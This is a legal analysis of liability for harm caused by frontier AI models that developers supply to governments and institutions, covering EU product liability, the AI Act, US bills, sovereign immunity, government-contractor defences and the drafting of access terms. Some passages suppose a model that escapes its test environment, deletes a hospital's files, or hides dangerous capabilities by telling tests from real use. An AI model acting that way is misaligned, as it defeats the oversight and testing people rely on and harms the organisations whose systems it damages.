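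Product liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer must pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product, especially software that stays on the supplier's machines.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024; Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A hosted model is therefore a product under EU law, even though supplying it may not be an export under American law. The directive also covers products supplied for free as part of a commercial activity, so giving partners free credits, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, would not exempt a developer.

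However, information and mere source code are not products. This exception does not help the developer if a model deletes a hospital's files. But if the model recommends a bad repair and an engineer carries it out, the developer may argue that it supplied only information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect. A warning does not stop an otherwise defective product from being defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. These rules suit malfunctions. Misuse and compromise are harder cases, because a model that writes attack code for someone with a valid key is doing what the developer built it to do. The position changes if someone stole access through a flaw in the product itself. The European Parliament and Council provided that a third party's act, such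 as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where a defect also contributed to the damage.

Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid an individual can take over the claim. They can recover for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes;
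- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for professional purposes.

The directive therefore does not cover the bank's €10 million or the hospital's claim for deleted records, but a patient injured because a doctor could not see a deleted file may have a claim.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Anthropic's Irish company, which contracts with European customers, might count as an importer. A host provider's European subsidiary might too, depending on who first supplies the model in the EU. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A security firm that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then sells the result becomes a manufacturer itself. If several of these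 companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

The law also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The defendant can rebut the presumption, but a developer that kept no records under zero data retention may have little evidence to do so.

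The most important defence for frontier models concerns defects that nobody could have discovered. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the developer knew. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss. A developer might rely on this finding to show that a defect was undiscoverable, but the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the product was under the manufacturer's control. For a hosted model, that period lasts as long as the developer can update it. Member states may exclude the defence for particular types of product.

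No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and no national law can cap it.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. ENISA had Mythos 5 by September, so the 1985 directive, with its uncertainty about software, probably governs that version. A substantial update after 9 December would bring the updated model under the new rules. Developers release new models every few months, so most restricted models should soon be covered.

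A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service. If an unreleased model escapes its isolated environment during government testing and damages somebody's computer, the developer may be able to rely on this exemption, and the victim may have to prove negligence.

### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who cannot use product liability. It would have made negligence easier for both individuals and companies to prove by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presuming a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a victim such as the bank still has to rely on ordinary national law.

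Members of the European Parliament are still arguing about whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new approach. In a parliamentary debate in October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. One Green member wanted it to cover testing and development too, which would close the gap for models that are not yet on the market. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, and it does not give the bank a right to compensation.

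Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign human oversight to competent people. Article 26 will apply only to some uses, such as certain safety functions in critical infrastructure, because a model's power alone does not make it high-risk. The AI omnibus, an amending package that the Commission proposed largely to postpone the high-risk rules, has delayed a core part of the Act. An institution should check when Article 26 begins to apply before basing a contract on it.

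The Article 55 duties can help a victim indirectly. Under the new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Lawyers will probably argue about whether Article 55 is such a requirement. In a negligence claim, a developer that skipped a test required by Article 55 would find it hard to show that it took reasonable care.

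Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A power company that protects its own network would not normally qualify, and a cybersecurity agency may not qualify for its work helping hospitals and businesses. The exclusion also covers AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, so a developer that supplies the same model to civilian customers probably keeps its Article 55 duties. The product liability directive has no exclusion for national security, so a person injured by a malfunction during secret work could in principle claim against the developer. Secrecy might, however, prevent that person from learning what had happened.

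### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American victims depend mainly on state negligence and product liability law. Courts have traditionally treated products as physical things, and it remains unsettled whether a hosted model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated its app as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. The parties later agreed to settle, so this is only one trial judge's view. Product liability would rarely help the bank anyway, because American courts also tend to exclude pure economic loss from it.

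The new state laws on frontier AI regulate developers but do little for victims. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. The Act also requires them to report critical safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and also relies on the attorney general for enforcement. A victim could still use a published framework in a negligence case, for example to show that the developer promised monitoring it did not carry out.

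Several federal proposals would go further:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
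- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the talks in September.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, as reported by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would cover the operators of the agents as well as the developers, so institutions should watch it too.
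- In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This is the proposal most directly aimed at victims outside the contract.

None of these was law in early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters must then reintroduce it. The Democrats take control of both chambers that month and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

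The proposals to override state law could matter to victims as much as those that create new liability. Ordinary negligence law does not target AI development, so the June draft, as worded, would probably not override it. The effect of the Senate bill will depend on text that does not yet exist. An agreement lasting several years should require the parties to renegotiate the division of losses if a new liability statute substantially changes it.

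### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Legislators choosing between these rules can start from the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to prevent it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose an institution has a 2% chance each year that criminals will steal its access and cause a €10 million loss, which makes the expected loss €200,000 a year. The institution can cut the chance to 0.5% by using physical security keys and replacing its credentials every week, which costs €20,000 a year. The developer can halve whatever risk remains by spending €600,000 a year on monitoring that protects 200 customers, or €3,000 per customer.

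| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Monitoring only | €3,000 | €100,000 | €103,000 |
| Better credentials only | €20,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| Both | €23,000 | €25,000 | €48,000 |

If the institution bears the whole loss, it will improve its credentials, but the developer will have no financial reason to monitor. If the developer bears it, the developer will monitor, but the institution may leave its credentials as they are. The best result requires both precautions, so it makes sense to hold each party responsible for its own. Negligence law can do this in theory, because each precaution costs less than the loss it prevents. A contract can do it more reliably by stating what each party must do.

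The example assumes that somebody knows the numbers, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in the supply chain has complete information about the risks. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Users know their own plans but may not know about weaknesses that others have already found. Companies keep some risks confidential, and other risks appear only when several parties' technologies interact.

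In the example of the hospital whose patient files the model deletes, the developer may know that the model sometimes looks for ways out of a test environment, but not that this hospital's test copy shares a password with the live system. The hospital's contractor may know about the password but see no danger in it. The host provider may know neither fact. Each of them could have prevented the accident with very little effort or expense if they had known what the others knew.

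Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to each party's knowledge, control, ability to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. This seems fair, but it leaves courts with four factors to measure and no rule for cases where they conflict. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, prefers to leave final authority over particular actions with the organisation that uses the model, because it knows the context and bears the consequences. That is a good reason to let a hospital decide when a model may access patient records, but a weaker reason to make the hospital pay for a defect it could not have discovered.

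### Strict liability or a safe harbour

If nobody can see the whole chain, the law can put the loss on whoever can best learn about the risk and act on it. This is probably the best argument for making developers strictly liable. A developer can compare incidents across all its customers, and when it corrects a model, every customer benefits. Singhal points out that a flaw in the model also reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what happened inside a secretive company. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc reports that he did so after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

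The main objection is that developers cannot control everything their customers do. A developer that had to pay for the harm caused by every dishonest analyst or stolen laptop might refuse to supply foreign agencies, or might insist on seeing all the agencies' work, which many would not accept. The institution would also have less reason to protect its credentials. A developer could recover some of its losses from the institution by contract, but only if the institution can pay and the contract is enforceable.

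A safe harbour would instead protect developers that follow an approved standard. It could give them complete immunity, a limit on damages or a presumption that they took reasonable care. Developers would know in advance what they had to do and might be more willing to supply institutions whose staff they cannot supervise. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the American nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certification and document their safety work.

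But they also acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the harm an accident can cause. The victims or the public must bear whatever the cap leaves unpaid. An approved standard can also fall behind the technology, and a developer with immunity would have little reason to do more than the standard requires. The tugboat's owner would have escaped liability under a rule that accepted common practice. Singhal criticises safety frameworks for letting developers set their own thresholds. A safe harbour based on those frameworks would therefore let defendants write the test of their own conduct. The EU's product liability directive would prevent a member state from capping an injured person's claim under the directive.

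Developers of models supplied to allied institutions should probably be strictly liable for malfunctions, while liability for misuse and compromise should depend on fault. The developer knows most about malfunctions and can correct them for everyone, while the institution has more control over its staff and credentials. Compliance with an externally audited standard should count as evidence of care but should not decide the case. The new EU directive already comes close to this for individuals, but companies and public bodies harmed by a malfunction would need new legislation to get the same protection.

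## When one of the parties is a government

Dividing responsibility by fault only works if the victim can take the party at fault to court. Many allied institutions are part of a state, and sovereign immunity may prevent such a suit. The developer may likewise hold a signed promise of repayment that no court will enforce. The outcome depends largely on whether the claimant is suing its own government or a foreign one, and on what the state agreed to in advance.

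### Suing one's own government

Most democracies let people sue their own state for negligence. Britain has done so since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, and German courts hear claims against German public bodies whose officials breach their duties. The United States allowed such claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but with many exceptions.

Suppose an employee of an American cybersecurity agency leaves an access key exposed, and criminals use it to attack a bank in Ohio. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the bank must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years. It can sue if the agency refuses the claim or has not answered after six months. A judge, without a jury, then decides whether a private employer would be liable under the law of the place where the carelessness happened. The bank has to prove fault, because the Act does not allow strict liability, and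 it cannot get punitive damages. The Act covers only the government's own employees, so if a contractor left the key exposed, the bank has to sue the contractor.

Congress kept the government immune from claims over "discretionary functions" so that judges would not review policy decisions through damages claims. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a rule specified exactly what the official had to do, the immunity does not apply. If the official had a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy.

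For example, if the agency's rules require staff to replace keys every week and an employee skips a month, the employee had no choice for the law to protect, and the bank's claim can go ahead. If senior officials instead decided on monthly replacement because their analysts had more urgent work, the government will argue that they were weighing security against limited staff, and it has a good chance of winning. An access agreement can therefore help victims by requiring the agency to issue the security conditions as binding internal rules, though the agency's lawyers may resist this for the same reason.

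Congress also excluded claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this to any injury suffered abroad, even if the wrongful act took place in the United States. The German bank that lost €10 million therefore could not sue an American agency under the Act. If it sued the United States in Germany, a German court would probably treat the defence of government networks as a sovereign act and uphold immunity. That would leave the bank to sue the developer, the host provider or a contractor.

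### Suing a foreign government

The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 and the UK State Immunity Act 1978 both make foreign states immune by default, then list exceptions. The exception that matters most to a developer covers commercial activity.

American judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and ignoring its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court gave the example of a government buying boots or bullets for its army, which is commercial because private companies buy things the same way. Buying access to a hosted model looks commercial on this test, even if the buyer is an intelligence agency. The activity also needs a connection with the United States, such as a payment due there. The British Act treats any contract for the supply of goods or services as commercial, so a developer could probably sue in London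 on an indemnity in an access agreement.

A claim for breach of the conditions on use is less certain. If a foreign agency uses the model to spy on a journalist, the developer will call the dispute a breach of contract, but the agency will argue that espionage is an exercise of sovereign power, not something private companies do. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune from a hospital employee's suit over his alleged arrest and torture, even though the dispute began with his employment contract.

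Victims of state hacking have a harder time suing a government than developers do, because the hacking is rarely commercial. Both Acts have an exception for injuries on home soil, but it mainly covers physical harm to people and property, so it would not help a bank with a purely financial loss. American courts also tend to require that the whole wrong took place in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court used that rule to reject a claim by an American citizen in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting a home computer with spyware, since the alleged spying began abroad. The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in 2024, in a case that two dissidents brought against Bahrain. It treated the remote manipulation of a computer in Britain as an act in Britain, and accepted psychiatric harm as personal injury. A claimant would need to check whether the UK Supreme Court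 has since changed or overturned that ruling.

Under the American Act, a foreign company counts as part of the state if the state directly owns most of its shares. A state-owned power company can therefore claim immunity in an American court, but a privately owned competitor cannot, even if both signed the same access agreement. In Britain, a state-owned company that is legally separate from the state is immune only when it exercises sovereign authority, which would not normally include running a power grid.

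### Collecting the money

A claimant that overcomes a state's immunity from suit still has to collect, and state property has its own immunity from seizure. Under the British Act, a state that agrees to the jurisdiction of the courts has not thereby agreed to enforcement. Without the state's written consent, the claimant can seize only property in commercial use. The American Act also protects most non-commercial property, and it generally allows seizure of a state's commercial property only on a further ground, such as a waiver, an arbitral award or a link between the property and the claim. Embassy accounts and central-bank reserves usually cannot be seized. A national cybersecurity agency may own no commercial property abroad.

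The British Act also prevents a court from issuing an injunction against a foreign state that has not consented in writing. This may matter more to a developer than the rules on seizure. If a foreign agency is passing access keys to somebody outside the agreement, the developer would rather have a court order to stop it than damages three years later.

Arbitration makes collection easier but not quick. In 2005 Devas signed a contract for satellite capacity with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Antrix ended the contract in 2011 after the Indian cabinet decided that the country needed the frequencies for defence and other public uses. Devas won $562.5 million from arbitrators in 2015. The federal appeals court for the western United States enforced the award in August 2026, when it was worth over $2 billion with interest, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Enforces $2B Devas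 Satellite Award*. The court also rejected the objection that the case belonged in another country's courts. Law360's *9th Circ. Widens Arbitration Split, But Will High Court Step In?* reports that appeals courts disagree about that objection, so the Supreme Court may take it up.

### EU agencies and NATO

ENISA, an EU agency that belongs to no single state, has no general immunity from suit. The law that applies to each of its contracts governs its liability under that contract, and the contract can give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction. EU legislation calls a clause that does this an "arbitration clause", so a developer that wants actual arbitrators, like the sole arbitrator in Dublin in Anthropic's standard terms, should say so explicitly in the contract.

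A victim without a contract can claim compensation from ENISA only in the EU's own courts. In general, the victim must show that ENISA committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused actual damage. Carelessness alone is not enough. If the victim wins, the EU will almost certainly pay, but nobody may seize its property without permission from the Court of Justice.

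NATO is much better protected. Under the Ottawa Agreement of 1951, the organisation is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives immunity in a particular case, and no waiver can extend to the seizure of its property. The agreement contains no exception for commercial activity. NATO's military headquarters come under a separate protocol from 1952, but a supplier may do no better against them. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the immunity of SHAPE, NATO's main military headquarters, against a company that claimed unpaid bills for fuel supplied to the forces in Afghanistan. The same immunity would probably keep a dispute over misuse of a model out of a national court.

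NATO is supposed to provide ways to settle its contract disputes out of court, so the supplier has to negotiate one before signing. For a large agreement, the supplier could also ask a member state to sign as guarantor.

### Sheltering behind a government customer

When the government is immune, the supplier becomes the obvious defendant. The supplier may reply that it only followed the government's instructions. American law sometimes accepts that defence, and the Supreme Court decided two important cases on it in 2026.

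The older rule comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes for the government on the Missouri River washed away part of a neighbour's land. The contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within its instructions.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended the idea to the design of equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a supplier is protected if:

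1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Few hosted models would meet the first condition. The US Supreme Court explained in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that the defence generally does not cover a stock model or a defect on which the specifications were silent. The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can supply that capacity and still include any safety feature state law requires, so the defence does not excuse leaving the feature out. A developer that sells an agency the same model it sells to banks is in a similar position. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers describe its services as "commercial items", and a victim's lawyer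 would quote that phrase to argue that the defence does not apply.

A custom model for national security is a better candidate. Suppose an agency tells the developer in writing to remove the refusals that stop a model from writing attack code, and the developer warns that a stolen key would then be far more dangerous. A victim who sues over the missing refusals might well lose. But if the model causes harm by breaking out of a test environment, the specifications probably never mentioned that behaviour. Nobody can yet specify a model's behaviour as precisely as a hatch hinge, and it is hard to prove that a model conformed to a specification across every possible request.

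The government contractor defence rests on the interests of the US government, so instructions from a Polish ministry would not trigger it. The EU's product liability directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, but a customer's specification does not count as one.

*Hencely* concerned a failure to supervise. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor at the American air base at Bagram, Afghanistan. In 2016 he detonated a suicide vest there, killing five people and wounding 17. One of the wounded, the soldier Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for negligence. The Army had found that Fluor let Nayeb check out tools he did not need for his job and, in violation of base rules, failed to escort him to the exit after a shift. Lower courts threw out the case, reasoning that state negligence law does not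 apply in a war zone.

On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court revived Hencely's lawsuit against Fluor by six votes to three. The government had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged failures, so Fluor could not rely on the government's immunity. Hencely still has to prove the claims. In the closest parallel with trusted access, the Army had itself screened Nayeb, learned of past involvement with the Taliban, and approved Nayeb for work anyway. That approval did not protect Fluor from a claim about its later conduct. On the same reasoning, US government approval of a recipient should not protect a developer that neglects the monitoring it promised.

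Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military and would demand sensitive documents to do so. If a victim sued an AI developer over an agency's misuse of its system, the developer would also need sensitive government documents. The agency's logs may be the only proof that the developer followed instructions, and the government may refuse to release them.

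Two months earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) on whether a contractor can appeal immediately when a judge rejects its *Yearsley* defence before trial. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees sued over policies that required them to clean common areas without pay, under threat of solitary confinement, and set their pay for other work at $1 a day. GEO replied that the government had directed the policies, but the trial judge found no such instruction in the contract. GEO wanted to appeal at once, claiming that it shared the government's immunity.

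The Supreme Court refused. *Yearsley* gives a contractor a possible defence to liability but no immunity from suit, and sovereign immunity "belongs alone to the Government". A party with immunity can avoid trial altogether, while a contractor with a defence may have to hand over its documents, pay for a trial and lose it before it can appeal.

A developer that relies on government direction should therefore get specific instructions in writing, because a general statement that the agency will use the model for cyber defence authorises very little. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) expects *Menocal* to change how contractors price risk, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts the same of *Hencely*. Developers who want broader protection will have to ask Congress, which has granted it before,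 for example to contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme. Congress could also leave the matter to the courts, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

American courts have been no more willing to let a supplier claim a foreign government's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes the spyware Pegasus and says its customers are governments. In April and May 2019, Pegasus reached about 1,400 WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's servers. Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, a note from WhatsApp's lawyers, reports that the victims included journalists and human rights activists.

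WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, sued NSO in California. NSO argued that it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and was entitled to the immunity that protects their officials. A trial judge rejected this argument in 2020, and three appeal judges unanimously agreed with that decision the next year. Judge Forrest (2021), in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act governs every claim of foreign sovereign immunity by an organisation. A private company has no such immunity, even if its customers are governments, because it is neither a state nor a state-owned body.

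The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in late 2024. In May 2025 a jury found that NSO had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). This reduced the total award to about $4.4 million.

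Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had told the court that such an order could put it out of business, so the injunction may have harmed NSO more than the damages did. But NSO says the order does not apply to its government customers, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO has appealed the liability finding, the injunction and the damages. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, and the parties were still filing arguments in August 2026.

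Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, relying on a Meta investigator who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the investigator had found them, because it feared this would help spyware makers avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton refused the request in October, saying that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. An AI developer that detects misuse through secret methods could easily face the same choice between revealing those methods and losing in court.

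The ruling on immunity applies directly to AI developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies too. The finding of liability applies less directly, because NSO's product exists to get into phones without their owners' consent, whereas trusted-access terms forbid unauthorised attacks. A developer is furthest from NSO's position when its model writes code that the customer runs elsewhere, and closer when the model itself carries out the attack, step by step, from machines the developer operates.

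Victims cannot count on the same result as WhatsApp, a wealthy American company whose servers NSO had used. In September 2026 a court in California dismissed a separate suit by members of El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose journalists had Pegasus on their phones. The plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

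### Why a US agency cannot sign an open-ended indemnity

A developer that has to pay for an agency's mistake will want the agency to reimburse it, but an American agency usually cannot promise to. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit the government to spending money that Congress has not yet provided, and knowingly breaking that rule is a crime. Suppose an agency budgets $3 million for a model and promises to cover all third-party claims. One intrusion could produce a claim for $50 million, and the official who signed would have committed Congress to paying the difference.

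A supplier without a written indemnity can expect little help from the courts. The chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War paid to settle veterans' lawsuits and then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to read an unwritten indemnity into their contracts, partly because the Anti-Deficiency Act would normally have prevented officials from agreeing to one. Congress has authorised exceptions for some unusually hazardous defence work.

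Anthropic prepared a version of its commercial terms for federal customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft. The copy in circulation in 2025 predates the restricted models, but it shows how much a developer gives up:

| Subject | Standard terms | Federal version |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party claims caused by the customer's misuse | The customer indemnifies Anthropic | No indemnity from agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act |
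| Disputes | Arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco | Claims against the agency follow the Contract Disputes Act |
| Supply during a dispute | No promise to continue | Anthropic continues until the dispute is finally resolved |
| Governing law | Irish or Californian | US federal |
| Personal injury from Anthropic's gross negligence | Limits on liability apply as far as the law allows | Limits do not apply |

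Anthropic did not replace the missing indemnity. It could still sue the agency for breach of contract, but the general limits on liability would exclude indirect losses and cap the rest at the fees the reseller paid Anthropic for the agency's use over the previous 12 months. If those fees were $400,000 and a victim won $10 million from Anthropic, Anthropic would bear at least $9.6 million. By contrast, OpenAI's claim for breach under its Trusted Access terms might have no cap.

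The federal version also contains a conflict that a negotiated agreement should resolve. Anthropic may terminate or suspend access immediately for a breach, as far as the Contract Disputes Act and other law permit, but it also promises to keep performing while a dispute is pending. If an agency denies that its analyst misused the model, each side can point to a clause in its favour.

Other governments have their own budget rules. The German constitution, for example, requires a federal statute before the government gives a guarantee that could lead to spending in later years, and the statute must state the maximum amount or allow it to be calculated. A developer should ask any ministry which law allows it to make the promise, and up to what amount.

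### Clauses that help

No official can waive the immunity of the United States, because only Congress has that power. Allied governments often have more freedom, at least in commercial contracts. For them, a clause might read:

> The Ministry will answer for the Agency's obligations under this agreement. The Ministry, for itself and the Agency, irrevocably waives immunity from suit, from arbitration, from injunctions, and from enforcement of any judgment or award against property in commercial use. This waiver does not extend to military or diplomatic property. The Ministry will pay within 60 days any sum awarded against either of them, and accepts service of legal documents at the address below.

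The waiver has to mention enforcement and injunctions separately, because a British court will not infer consent to either from consent to be sued. The developer loses very little by excluding military and diplomatic property, which it could hardly ever seize, and the exclusion makes the clause much easier for a ministry to sign. The developer should also ask for evidence that the signatory has the power to waive the state's immunity, since the head of a cybersecurity agency, for example, may not have it.

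Arbitration helps with both kinds of immunity. A state that agrees in writing to arbitrate generally loses its immunity from court proceedings about the arbitration. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries will recognise the award. Hearings can be private, which suits a security agency. The parties can also agree that an expert with security clearance will examine secret evidence and report only the conclusions, which might have spared WhatsApp its choice in the contempt case. But arbitrators have no authority over a victim who did not sign the agreement.

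A choice of law serves a narrower purpose, which is mainly to stop a government from escaping its obligations by changing its own contract law. Under the British Act, choosing English law does not by itself amount to a waiver. An agency will often insist on its national law, and a developer can reasonably accept that in return for the waiver and neutral arbitrators.

The agreement should name a ministry with its own budget as the paying authority, because the agency using the model may have no money of its own. It should also state whether parliament must approve a payment and give an address for legal documents. Without an agreed address, a claimant suing a foreign state in London normally has to send the documents through the Foreign Office, and the state then gets two months to respond.

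The developer should also get the agency to promise to provide the records needed to defend against a third party's claim. If secrecy prevents their release, the ministry could agree to reimburse the developer up to a fixed sum.

All these promises protect the developer. A waiver given only to the developer does not help the bank, because the agency could still claim immunity if the bank sued it directly. The ministry could extend the waiver to anyone harmed by the agency's use of the model, and an allied government that wants its institutions to be trusted has some reason to do so. Few finance ministries are likely to agree unless the clause also caps total liability.

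## Writing the conditions on use

A waiver of immunity helps a developer only if the developer can show that the institution broke a promise, so the agreement has to describe permitted use precisely. That description also affects who pays. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer's indemnity depends largely on whether the use violated Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models.

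### Which terms are public

OpenAI publishes the main conditions for Daybreak on a help page, and Anthropic publishes its commercial terms and usage policy. But under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers in a trusted-access programme may have to accept additional terms, which Anthropic shows them before granting access. Neither those terms nor the scope OpenAI approves for each Daybreak customer is public. An institution should ask for both at the start, because they may contradict what its lawyers have concluded from the public texts.

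Anthropic can also change its published commercial terms, which include the usage policy, on 30 days' notice, so it could forbid in March a use it allowed in January. The institution should attach a dated copy of the policy to its agreement and specify that later changes apply only if the institution accepts them. The developer will want an exception for newly discovered dangers, which is reasonable if the institution can then end the agreement without penalty.

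### Permitted purpose

OpenAI limits Daybreak to "authorized defensive cybersecurity work". This limit stops a model that writes attack code from becoming a general tool for espionage or policing, but people can honestly disagree about what counts as "defensive". For example, a national agency might trace stolen health records to a rented server abroad, and its analysts might use the model to break into the server and delete the copies before the thieves can sell them. The analysts would sincerely call this defence, but the company that owns the server would disagree.

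OpenAI narrows the gap by confining use to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authority to test. A drafter can do the same by describing systems and activities and leaving motives out:

> The Institution may use the Model to find, confirm and repair security flaws in the systems listed in Annex A, and to analyse malicious software in an isolated environment. It may not use the Model to enter, alter or disrupt any other system, even to stop or investigate an attack.

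An agency whose legal duties include disrupting attackers will not agree to the last sentence and should openly ask for a separate permission instead. Such permissions exist. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for US defence users allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

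### Authority over the systems tested

Institutions often get permission from someone who has no right to give it. A hospital's IT manager might ask the agency to test the patient records system, which runs on a software company's cloud account and exchanges data with a laboratory's server. The hospital controls neither the account nor the server. If the model follows the connection into the laboratory's server, the agency has broken into a system whose owner never agreed to the test, even though the agency holds a signed letter from the hospital.

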